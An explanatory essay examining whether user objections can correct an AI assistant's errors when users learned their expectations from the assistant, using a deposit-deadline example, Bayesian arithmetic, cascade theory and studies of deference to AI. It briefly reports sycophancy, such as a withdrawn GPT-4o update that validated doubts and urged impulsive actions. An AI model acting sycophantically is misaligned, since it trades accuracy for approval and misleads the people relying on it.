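# Can User Pushback Correct an AI Assistant That Shapes What Its Users Expect?

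## Accumulated beliefs, user expectations and the assumption that pushback corrects errors

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, using large language models that learn patterns from very large amounts of text. Some of what the assistants tell people is false. Developers look for errors before they release a model, but they cannot try every question the public will ask, so users have to find some of the mistakes. Developers and users often assume that if an assistant has a fact wrong, somebody who knows better will object, and that the objections will eventually correct it.

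The assumption that pushback corrects errors is reasonable when users bring their own knowledge to the conversation, but less safe when their expectations came from the assistant itself. Such users have no reason to object to an error they already believe, and they may object when the assistant later gives the correct answer.

In an invented case, a tenant moves out of an apartment on June 1 and asks an assistant when the landlord must return the deposit. The assistant answers that landlords have 30 days, but the local law gives them 14. The tenant therefore waits until July 1 instead of June 15, tells a roommate that the limit is 30 days, and repeats this on a housing forum. Other tenants and some landlords ask the same question and get the same answer. Those landlords start returning deposits on day 28 and seem punctual. After a year or two, people in the area expect to wait 30 days. Then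 the developer releases a version that answers 14, and some of these people tell the new version that it is wrong.

Nobody in this story is unusually careless. Thirty days is a plausible figure, and few people open a statute over a two-week delay.

### Terms

Pushback, or an objection, is a user's statement that an assistant's answer is wrong or doubtful, such as "I thought it was 14 days." Closing the window or clicking a thumbs-down button without comment does not count, although a developer may learn something from either.

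An expectation is what a user thinks the right answer is before reading the assistant's reply. It is a copied expectation if the user got it from the assistant's earlier answers, directly or through other people. The roommate in the example has a copied expectation despite never having used the assistant. The independent signal is the part of user feedback that the assistant's outputs did not cause. This signal can still be inaccurate. For example, a tenant who used to live in a city with a 21-day rule might object to both 30 days and 14 days, and would be wrong both times.

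Deference means adopting a system's answer without checking it against one's own knowledge or another source. It is often sensible, since nobody can check everything. Sycophancy is a fault in the model, a tendency to put agreeing with or pleasing the user ahead of accuracy. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe it as "undue agreement". The term can cover more than flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, includes validating users' doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions among the symptoms.

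When a user defers to the assistant and the assistant sycophantically adopts the user's view, the two can agree on 30 days without either having checked. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a related state in their mathematical model. In these "trust traps", people keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them while both drift away from their surroundings.

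An accumulated belief is a claim or disposition that an assistant carries from one answer to the next. "Belief" is shorthand here and implies nothing about an inner life.

### Where a belief accumulates

An assistant can hold the 30-day figure in the text of the current conversation, in stored memory about a user, or in the model's weights. Li and colleagues draw the same distinction and do not assume that every assistant learns new weights from each conversation. The distinction matters because an objection reaches each place by a different route, and some objections reach only the text of the current conversation.

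The conversation is the easiest to correct. A model bases each reply on the exchange so far, so once "30 days" appears in the first answer, a letter to the landlord drafted five minutes later will probably repeat it. If the tenant then writes that the limit is 14 days, that correction becomes part of the exchange too, and the next draft can reflect it. The repair is immediate, but unless a memory feature saves it, it ends with the chat, and the next tenant who asks is still told 30 days.

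Stored memory is text about a user that a product keeps outside the model and supplies to it in later chats. This memory has become much more automatic. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the system wrote mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". In April 2025 the company added a background process that compiles memory from many past chats, and its 2026 system builds on that process. One reason for the change was that saved notes tended to go stale and eventually become incorrect. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memory by topic while the user chats, and the feature is on by default on consumer plans. Gemini can also draw on past chats, and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* says this setting was on by default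 when it was introduced there.

These memory features are meant to record facts about the user, not housing law, so they would probably store the error as a personal detail, such as "expects the deposit back by July 1". That is harder to recognize as a legal mistake than a statement of the law, and it can affect a later answer about the tenant's budget or a dispute with the landlord.

A user can correct such an entry with some effort. In Claude, they can open a topic and edit or delete it, or state the correction in a chat, and the change applies to later conversations. ChatGPT offers similar controls, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the summary that users see as a high-level view that may omit details. The sources listed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original material in place, and deleting a chat does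 not necessarily delete a separate memory saved from it. Claude's memory entries also remain after the chats they came from are deleted. The tenant may therefore have to correct the figure in more than one place, and the correction applies only to their own account.

An error in a model's weights affects every user of that model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes weights as large sets of numbers whose values shift slightly during training as the model picks up patterns. The wrong answer about deposits is a tendency of the whole model, so an engineer can't look up a single entry and change it from 30 to 14.

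An objection in one chat does not by itself change the model's weights, so the same model answers the next tenant a minute later. The objection can affect answers to other users only if the developer collects the conversation and keeps it after any selection, and it then influences a later round of training. In one stage of that training, as OpenAI explained in 2025, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The company tries to reward several things, including accuracy and whether users like the response.

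The company, the type of account and the user's settings determine which conversations can be used for training. The current rules are in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and its counterpart for commercial customers, and in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Company | Ordinary consumer chats | Chats on which the user gives feedback | Business accounts |
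|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train models unless the user opts out | The whole conversation may train models, even after an opt-out | Excluded by default |
| Anthropic | May train models if the user allows it; chats flagged for safety review may train safety models | The company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | Excluded by default, unless the customer sends feedback or otherwise agrees |
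| Google | May train models while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | With the setting off, feedback still lets the company use up to the last 24 hours of chats | Different terms may apply |

Pressing thumbs-down can therefore matter more than writing a correction. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training writes a careful paragraph citing the 14-day rule, the paragraph stays out of the training data. If the same user also presses thumbs-down, the whole conversation may go in, including that paragraph. Law firms, property managers and housing charities probably employ many of the people who know the rule well, and if they use business accounts, their objections also stay out by default.

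All of these rules describe what a company may do with a conversation, but they don't guarantee that anyone will act on an objection in it. Google does describe one direct route to correction, in which human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether responses were inaccurate, and suggest better ones that the company uses to improve its models. A reviewer who looked up the statute could supply the right figure even if the user never questioned the wrong one.

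The figure can also get into the model's weights through sources other than chat data. OpenAI lists public forums and posts among its training sources, along with synthetic data, which models help generate. A developer might collect text like the tenant's forum post, and retraining (fitting a model again on data collected while an earlier version was in use) could then reinforce the error. The correct limit could also get into the weights through a forum post.

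### Five conditions for a correction

The claim that pushback corrects errors bundles together several claims, and they can fail separately. For one user's objection to correct the deposit error, five things have to be true:

1. The user has an expectation about the deadline that did not come from the assistant.
2. The user notices that the answer conflicts with it.
3. The user voices the conflict.
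4. The assistant responds to the merit of the objection.
5. The correction lasts.

Failures of the first condition are hard to see from outside. One tenant might accept "30 days" after checking a mistaken leaflet, and another because the assistant gave the same answer last year, but their transcripts would be the same. When the assistant changes its answer to 14 days, the second tenant's objection looks just like an informed one.

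A user who knows the rule may still miss the error. Someone who asks for a complete letter to a landlord may skim it and overlook the wrong deadline in the third paragraph. Someone who does notice may correct the number by hand and send the letter without telling the assistant. This is efficient for that user, since arguing with the assistant takes time and mostly benefits strangers.

The fourth condition is that the assistant changes its answer in response to good objections but not bad ones. An assistant that insists on 30 days when a user quotes the statute fails this condition, and so does one that gives way to everybody. The second assistant will agree with a tenant who says 14 days, and also with a tenant who says 21 because they remember the rule from another city. Read alone, the chat with the first tenant looks like a successful correction.

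A correction can last for the rest of a chat, carry over to one user's later chats, or apply to everyone who uses the model. When people say that users will correct an assistant, they usually mean the third kind. Even a correction that applies to everyone can be reversed if later training includes enough text that repeats the original error.

### The case for relying on users

Those five conditions apply to a single objection, but the assumption only requires that enough users meet them, and there are a great many users. Suppose 100,000 people ask about deposits in a year, one in a hundred knows the 14-day rule from a lease, a lawyer or the statute, and one in ten of those objects. The developer still receives 100 informed objections to a single wrong number. Few testing teams would give that much attention to deposit law in one jurisdiction.

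Users also reach situations that developers do not anticipate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's document on how its models should behave, acknowledges that real use contains a long tail of cases that appear only at scale and that no training process can cover. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec many times in response to public feedback. The GPT-4o update that the company withdrew is partial evidence that user feedback can reveal problems developers miss. Internal evaluations had generally looked good, but two days after finishing the release, staff monitoring early usage, user feedback and other signals concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. However, users in a small trial before the release had liked the update, so feedback had also helped the faulty version get released.

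Users also see outcomes that the developer doesn't. A tenant who asks the assistant about a deposit later finds out whether the money arrives, and may learn from a judge that the landlord was two weeks late. The developer's logs show only the answer and perhaps a thank-you, unless the tenant comes back and reports what happened.

People also get information from leases, government websites and neighbors, and some are landlords' lawyers. An objection that links to the statute is far more useful than a bare contradiction, because the assistant or a reviewer can check it. In principle, one such objection could settle the matter, however many people merely remember 30.

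This argument is strong for questions like the deposit deadline, where an authoritative text exists and people sometimes have reason to consult it. How far it extends depends on whether other sources stay independent of the assistant. If neighbors and forum posts got their figure from the assistant, a tenant who asks around will hear 30 days again. If the landlord also learned the rule from the assistant and returns the deposit on day 28, the outcome will seem to confirm it. The 100 informed objections still arrive each year, but the developer has to recognize them. After the model's answer changes to 14 days, those objections stop, and people who learned 30 from the earlier version begin to complain.

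## What an objection is worth when the user learned from the assistant

A developer who reads "I thought it was 14 days" in a chat log usually can't tell whether the user knows the law, so the comment is evidence of uncertain strength that the answer was wrong. The developer can work out how strong it is with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

The rule starts with the estimated odds of an error before the user comments. If one answer in ten is wrong, those odds are 1 to 9. The developer then estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often users make such a comment after a wrong answer as after a right one. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the comment is four times as common after wrong answers, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 4 in 13, or 31%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of an error unchanged,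 and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

If users tend to object to errors, a user who reads an answer without objecting gives some evidence that it is right, so silence has a likelihood ratio too. Expectations copied from the assistant affect silence and objections very differently, as a small model can show.

### A model with two possible answers

The model is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of how real users behave. Each question has two possible answers, one of them right. A share *c* of users have copied expectations, meaning they expect whatever answer the assistant has been giving. The rest formed their expectations independently, and each is right with probability *a*. Every user objects exactly when the answer differs from what they expected.

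Users with copied expectations never object, because the reply always matches. An independent user objects to a wrong answer if they hold the right one, and to a right answer if they are mistaken. The probability that a randomly chosen user objects is therefore:

- (1 − *c*)*a* if the answer is wrong
- (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*) if the answer is right

Dividing one by the other cancels (1 − *c*) and leaves *a*/(1 − *a*). If independent users are right 80% of the time, the ratio is 4, whatever the share of copied expectations. In this model, only users who got their expectation somewhere else object, so copying makes objections rarer but doesn't make each one less informative.

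Silence does lose its value as copying increases. Its likelihood ratio is 1 − (1 − *c*)*a* divided by 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*). With no copying this is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With 90% copying it is 0.92/0.98, or about 0.94, which is close to no evidence. The table shows this in counts for 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong, with one user reading each answer.

| | No copied expectations | 90% copied expectations |
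|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 100 wrong answers | 80 | 8 |
| Objections to the 900 right answers | 180 | 18 |
| Chance of an error after an objection | 31% | 31% |
| Silent users after the 100 wrong answers | 20 | 92 |
| Silent users after the 900 right answers | 720 | 882 |
| Chance of an error after silence | 2.7% | 9.4% |

When one user doesn't object, the chance that the assistant made an error falls from 10% to 2.7% if no users copy their expectations from the assistant, but only to 9.4% if nine in ten do.

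In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman worked through a similar problem, in which a novice hears two experts agree. He calls the second expert a "non-discriminating reflector" if they are just as likely to share the first expert's belief when it is false as when it is true. Using the same likelihood ratio, he shows that a reflector's agreement gives the novice no further evidence for the belief. This holds even if the reflector agrees only 40% of the time, provided the rate is the same for true and false beliefs.

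A user who copied their expectation from the assistant reflects the assistant in this sense. But a user who first heard "30 days" from the assistant and then checked it against the statute does not, because they would have found the mistake. Goldman allows that a belief that came through another person can still count as partly independent if the believer tested it. In the model, such users count as independent.

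Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could be informative, for example, if they chose well whom to follow. If people kept using an assistant because it had been right about parking fines and tax dates, their loyalty is evidence that it is reliable. But a developer who starts from a 10% error rate has already taken the assistant's general reliability into account, and the users' loyalty provides little evidence about deposits in particular.

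The assumption that users voice every mismatch is too strong. Lowering the rate equally for everyone leaves an objection four times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one, but it makes silence even weaker evidence that an answer is right. If a public copied none of its expectations from the assistant and voices one mismatch in ten, 8% of users object to wrong answers and 2% to right ones. The figures are the same for a public that voices every mismatch but copied 90% of its expectations. The objection rate alone therefore can't distinguish a shy public from one that learned from the assistant, but the two react differently when the developer fixes the error.

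### After the developer fixes the error

Suppose that 90% of users have copied the assistant's wrong answer, 30 days, and the developer corrects it to 14. Among the shy users, objections fall from 8% to 2%. Among the users who learned from the assistant, objections rise from 8% to 92%, because the 90% who copied the old answer all object, as do the 2% who are independent but mistaken.

With only two answers, the people who complain about 14 days are exactly the people who said nothing about 30. They know no more about the law than before, but their complaints seem to support the error more strongly than their silence did.

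A developer who assumes that all users are independent would expect 20% of them to object to a right answer and 80% to a wrong one. So the old answer, with 8% objecting, looked clearly right, and the new one, with 92% objecting, looks clearly wrong. If the developer gives in and restores 30 days, complaints drop back to 8%, which seems to confirm the decision.

A single objection also becomes weaker evidence when users have learned from the assistant. With 90% copying, it is almost no help to a developer who has replaced an answer and doesn't know whether the new one is right. A user objects with probability 0.98 if the new answer is wrong and 0.92 if it is right, a ratio of about 1.07. Silence is more informative, with a ratio of 0.25 at any level of copying, because only users who did not learn from the old version can agree with the new one.

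Knowing what share of users copied their expectations from the assistant would greatly help a developer interpret objections. If 90% had copied the assistant's answer, an 8% objection rate would point to an error, since a right answer would draw objections from only 2%. But if 60% had copied it, a right answer would also draw 8%. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one in the first case, or a right answer with a wrong one in the second, would raise objections to 92%. A developer who doesn't know the share therefore can't tell from these objection rates whether the change corrected an error or introduced one.

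Real users are less stubborn than those in the model, so 92% is an extreme. Someone who accepted 30 days from the assistant without checking may accept 14 in the same way, and others will have forgotten the old figure. But if independent users behave as before, objections still rise after the correction as long as more than about 7% of the users with copied expectations object.

### Why 1,000 silent users are not 1,000 confirmations

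Weak evidence from many users can be combined by multiplying their ratios, but only if, once it is settled whether the answer is right, one user's reaction doesn't help the developer predict the next user's. If that holds, then at 90% copying 22 silent users give a ratio of about 0.25, the same as one silent user when nobody copies, and 1,000 silent users in a row would make it nearly certain that the answer was right. It doesn't hold when the amount of copying varies from question to question. If a user is silent about the deposit deadline, this may be a question on which most people learned from the assistant, and then the next user will probably be silent too, whether or not the answer is right.

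Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size. If the reactions of any two users have correlation *r*, an average over *n* users is only as reliable as an average over

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent users. The denominator is the factor by which shared errors inflate the variance of the average. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but each user here shares some of their error with the other *n* − 1.

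For 1,000 users and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives about 10. This correlation is not large. If users are wrong 20% of the time, learning that one user is mistaken raises the chance that another is mistaken from 20% to 28%. Adding more such users barely helps, because the formula levels off at 1/*r*, so a million of them also count as about 10. Eleven tenants who had each looked up the deadline separately, with no correlation between their mistakes, would count for slightly more than the million.

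Independence is also a premise of the oldest mathematical argument for trusting a crowd, the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in his 1785 *Essai*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a majority vote between two answers, in which each voter is independently right with the same probability, above one half. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1. For example, if 11 independent users are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 99% of the time. Urken notes in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* that Condorcet's work also discusses how members of an assembly influence each other's votes.

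Objections from different users are not necessarily independent, even though the users sit in separate chats and never see each other's objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer independence from a lack of contact. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes, but voters who saw the same misleading evidence will still tend to err together. Users who learned from one assistant share its earlier answers as evidence.

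Copying also undermines the premise about competence. If independent users are right 80% of the time, but the assistant has the deadline wrong and 90% of users have copied it, a randomly chosen user has an 8% chance of expecting the right answer. Because that chance is below one half, a larger crowd makes a wrong majority more likely. This reversal begins once more than 37.5% of expectations are copies.

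### Why informed users may follow anyway

The model assumes independent users stick to what they know. But some of them will give up their own view when they see the assistant's answer, which can be reasonable.

Two papers published in 1992 showed how sensible individuals can disregard information that the group needs. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. General opinion favors A by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favor B. The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first and picks A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's choice, so they fall back on general opinion and choose A too. They would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and is in the same position as they were.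 The same is true for everyone who follows, and all 100 end up in A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade. In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, and each person has a private signal and sees everyone's earlier choices. If the first two adopt, the third will adopt even with a signal against it, and so will everyone after that. Their formulas imply that signals which are right 80% of the time still lead to a wrong cascade about 14% of the time, however many people take part. A large group that pooled its signals would almost never choose wrongly.

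An assistant's user is in a similar position to the second person in the queue. Suppose a tenant who is right about such questions 80% of the time expects 14 days, then reads "30 days" from an assistant that is right 90% of the time. The tenant's disagreement is the objection in the table, and it raises the chance that the assistant is wrong from 10% to 31%. The assistant is still more likely to be right, so a tenant who wants the best guess should accept 30 days and not object. But the developer would have learned more from hearing that the tenant originally expected 14 days.

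Bikhchandani and colleagues prove a related result about leaders. If the person who chooses first has slightly better information than the others, the second person defers and reveals nothing. Everyone from the third person on would be better off if the leader were slightly less informed than the rest, because the second person would then use their own information. By the same logic, if an assistant becomes so accurate that people stop using their own knowledge, its developer may learn less from them. The assistant can still be worth having, since its users get more right answers.

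The comparison has limits. People in a cascade see a line of earlier choices, while most users see one answer from one assistant. People in the models also see each other's choices but can't discuss them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of the theory, that learning from others can pool information efficiently as well as block learning completely.

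Cascades are also fragile. They rest on the signals of the first few people, so a public signal weaker than one person's private information can be enough to break one, "even if millions subsequently imitated," as Bikhchandani and colleagues put it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct an assistant, but it depends on people knowing that the millions were imitating. A tenant who has read "30 days" in ten forum posts and takes them for separate sources will need more persuading. Developers can make the same mistake. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) criticizes the practice of treating users' preferences as independent of the model that influenced them.

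### Counting objections and weighing reasons

A developer doesn't have to count objections if one of them cites the statute. In the paper's model, users reveal only which answer they expected, so it doesn't cover reasons like this.

By the same arithmetic, a reason can add a lot to an objection. A bare objection raises the chance of an error from 10% to 31%. If a reviewer then opens the statute, reads that the limit is 14 days, and gets such things right 99 times in 100, the chance rises to about 98%. The share of copied expectations affects how long the developer may have to wait for an objection that gives a reason, but it doesn't change the statute. If thousands of people later complain that the new answer should be 30 days, the reviewer can check the same page again.

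Goldman likewise treats experts' arguments and the number of experts who agree as separate kinds of evidence, and holds that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. But a novice often can't judge an argument's premises. A deposit statute is easy to read, but a user who objects to an answer about a rare drug interaction may cite evidence that only a pharmacologist can assess. A reviewer without that training has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the objector can answer the points on the other side. Quick, polished replies are a poor guide to expertise, as Goldman warns, and a worse one when anyone can ask an assistant to draft the objection.

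If the old version explained that landlords have 30 days because they need time to inspect the apartment, users may repeat the explanation as well as the number. Others may link to a forum post by somebody who asked the assistant. These objections look better supported than "I thought it was 30," but they still come from the assistant. A reason helps only if checking it leads to something the assistant did not produce, such as the statute or a court decision.

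Checking takes time, so a developer with millions of chats has to choose what to check, and counting objections is a natural way to do it. This works tolerably if copying is equally common on all questions, since wrong answers then draw four times as many objections as right ones, but it works badly if copying varies. If 95% of users have copied a wrong answer, only 4% of users object to it, while 20% object to a right answer on a new topic, where nobody has copied anything. A reviewer who starts with the highest complaint rate will look at the right answer first and may never get to the wrong one.

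The deposit deadline would go to the top of such a list only after the correction. If the reviewer checks the statute, this wastes an afternoon but does no other harm. It does harm if a developer or a training process uses the number of objections to decide whether the answer is correct.

On some questions, the developer mostly has to rely on what people report. Neither how long landlords in a particular town usually take to return a deposit nor whether a letter to one of them sounds too harsh can be looked up in a statute. For these questions, it matters again how many people would have said the same without the assistant.

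## Whether users notice errors and object to them

The two-answer model is based on the assumptions that users with independent expectations keep them after reading the assistant's answer and that they point out every mismatch. Researchers have tested the first assumption in experiments where they control when an AI is wrong. Evidence on the second comes from logs of real conversations.

### How often people follow a wrong answer

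Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven reasoning puzzles and let some participants consult a chatbot. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It added a short explanation each time. Participants could ignore the chatbot, and they typed their own final answers.

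In the first of three experiments, participants who had the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

The published rate of following wrong answers across all three experiments, which had 1,372 participants in total, is 73.2%. The 79.8% figure covers only the first experiment, as does the rounded 80% that Dolan (2026) quotes from Shaw in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. The combined rate is lower partly because some participants in the third experiment earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right.

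In the combined data, participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, they rejected it but gave a different wrong answer, like the tenant who remembers a 21-day rule from another city. If such a person objected, they would be right that the answer was wrong, but their objection wouldn't help correct it.

The 80% figure counts only the puzzles for which a participant opened the chatbot. Across all the puzzles with a wrong chatbot answer, participants consulted it and then gave its answer about 42% of the time. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, since the chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of how much the chatbot misled people. Nearly a third of the correct answers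 were lost, and the people who would have given them no longer had grounds to object to the chatbot's error.

Participants' average confidence also rose, from 65% without the chatbot to 77% with it, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

### What a rejection would tell the developer

In the earlier model, users objected four times as often after a wrong answer as after a right one. The participants in these experiments had no reason to tell the chatbot that it was wrong, but their rejections allow a similar calculation. The table shows what a developer could infer if users objected to every answer they rejected and 10% of answers were wrong.

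| Condition | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Ratio | Chance of an error after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 2.8 | 24% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 1.3 | 13% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | 0.8 | 9% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 5.4 | 38% |

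Without payment and feedback, the ratio was always below 4, and in the second experiment a rejection was almost no evidence that the answer was wrong. Participants with 30 seconds per puzzle rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, but this may be due to chance. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how well people told good advice from bad.

In the last row, participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had solved the puzzle. They rejected wrong answers about twice as often as the other participants in that experiment, and also accepted right answers more often. So people distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better when they had an incentive and immediate feedback. Since payment and feedback came together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. A tenant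 has a good reason to care about the deposit, but usually finds out whether the answer was right weeks after the chat, if ever.

Even this group did worse when the chatbot had the wrong answer (45.5% of puzzles solved) than when they had no chatbot (64.2%).

The people most likely to keep their own answers may never see the assistant's. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all. They trusted AI less than the others and enjoyed effortful thinking more, although they did no better on a short intelligence test. Their accuracy didn't depend on whether the chatbot had the right answer, so their views were independent of it, but people can't object to answers they haven't read. If the same is true outside the laboratory, an assistant's users include too few of the people whose objections would be most informative.

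### People who would have said "I don't know"

Many people who ask an assistant about deposits have no answer in mind. Without the assistant, they might have said they didn't know, or looked it up. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how AI advice affects whether people say they don't know, in five experiments with 3,132 participants.

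Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some also had advice from an AI model. The researchers wanted this advice to be wrong, because following good advice is sensible, so they picked details that online text seldom mentions and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. Three leading models they also tried all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how people treat an answer they are given, but little about how accurate people become with the assistants they normally use.

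In the experiment with the largest effect, "I don't know" and similar answers made up 44% of responses without AI and 3% with it. In the other four experiments, when no money was at stake, that share fell from between 17% and 36% to between 1% and 6%. Across all conditions without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. One experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence, which rose on average from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

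Copied expectations could plausibly form this way. A person who would have said "I don't know" has no prior belief for a wrong answer to contradict. After reading the AI's answer, they have an expectation, and these participants were far more confident in it than others were in what they could remember.

The advice must also have led some participants to give up an answer they knew or could have worked out, because those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that this is unusual. In earlier research, people typically moved only about a third of the way toward an adviser's view, even when averaging it with their own would have made them more accurate.

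Accuracy among participants with AI rose slightly, by five to seven percentage points, when they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the two experiments where they could choose whether to consult the AI, they also did so less often. But they still said "I don't know" only 2% to 8% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% for people without AI who had the same incentives. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries appear above search results, and it suppressed "I don't know" answers just as strongly.

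None of the experiments used an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, people would be wise to say "I don't know" less often, and they would get more answers right.

### Whether the error remains when the AI is gone

Expectations copied from an AI can distort later feedback only if people remember its answers after they close the chat. Several experiments have tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes when they work without it.

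In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue samples had more dark or light cells. People without help did this almost perfectly. A simulated AI labeled each sample positive or negative. In the first two experiments, it labeled about 50 of 60 samples correctly but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the second and third experiments, participants who had used the AI then classified more samples without it.

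Vicente and Matute later used the same procedure to test whether a warning helps (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 2026). In their third experiment, some participants read beforehand that AI systems can make errors and be biased, and a comparison group never used the AI. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | While using the AI | Afterwards, without it | Comparison group without AI |
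|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, third experiment, warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

In every row, people who had used the AI made more of its mistakes afterwards than people who had worked alone, though for the group that read the warning, the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. The warning made no clear difference while the AI was still giving advice. Warnings about bias can also make people trust a fair model less, according to research that Vicente and Matute cite.

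The mistakes also spread to new cases. The 2023 experiments included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer and the AI had never labeled. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 out of five of these in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. They seem to have learned something like a rule from the AI. Similarly, a tenant who learned that landlords have 30 days to return a deposit might assume that landlords also have 30 days to make repairs.

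Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the 2023 study, 58% reported noticing errors in the second experiment and 81% in the third. In the 2026 experiment in the table, more than 80% of the people who used the AI noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Many still followed its bad advice. To object usefully, users need to know which answers are wrong, which is much harder than knowing that the assistant is sometimes wrong.

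Experience did not protect people either. In the third 2023 experiment, the comparison group classified 40 samples alone before seeing the AI's labels, and the researchers expected this practice to make them more resistant to its errors. Their error rate on the critical samples still rose from 7% to 37%, even though they had shown that they knew the rule and the evidence was on the screen next to the AI's label. However, participants in these experiments rejected the wrong label about two-thirds of the time. They deferred much less than people in the film study, who mostly had nothing to check the answer against.

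Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that participants learned an AI's bias as well as copying its individual answers. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. After giving this first answer, they saw the AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. The AI had learned from other people's judgments, which leaned slightly towards sad, and it called 65% of the groups sad, although only half of them were. Before working with the AI, participants called 49.9% of the groups sad. In their first answers, this rose to 56.3% while they worked with the AI, and to 61.4% by the end.

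This didn't happen when participants saw other people's answers, partly because the AI was more biased and partly because participants responded differently to answers labeled as an AI's. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in only 11% of disagreements with another person. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, participants changed their answer in 32% of disagreements.

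People also misjudged where their views came from. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, with the help of several algorithms. One was accurate, and another overestimated the share by about 25 percentage points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the measured influence of the two was the same. A developer therefore can't reliably find copied expectations by asking users whether they got their answer from the assistant.

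Learning from an AI can also be useful. The accurate algorithm reduced the average error in participants' own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People who learned the right deposit deadline from the assistant can object if a new version gets it wrong.

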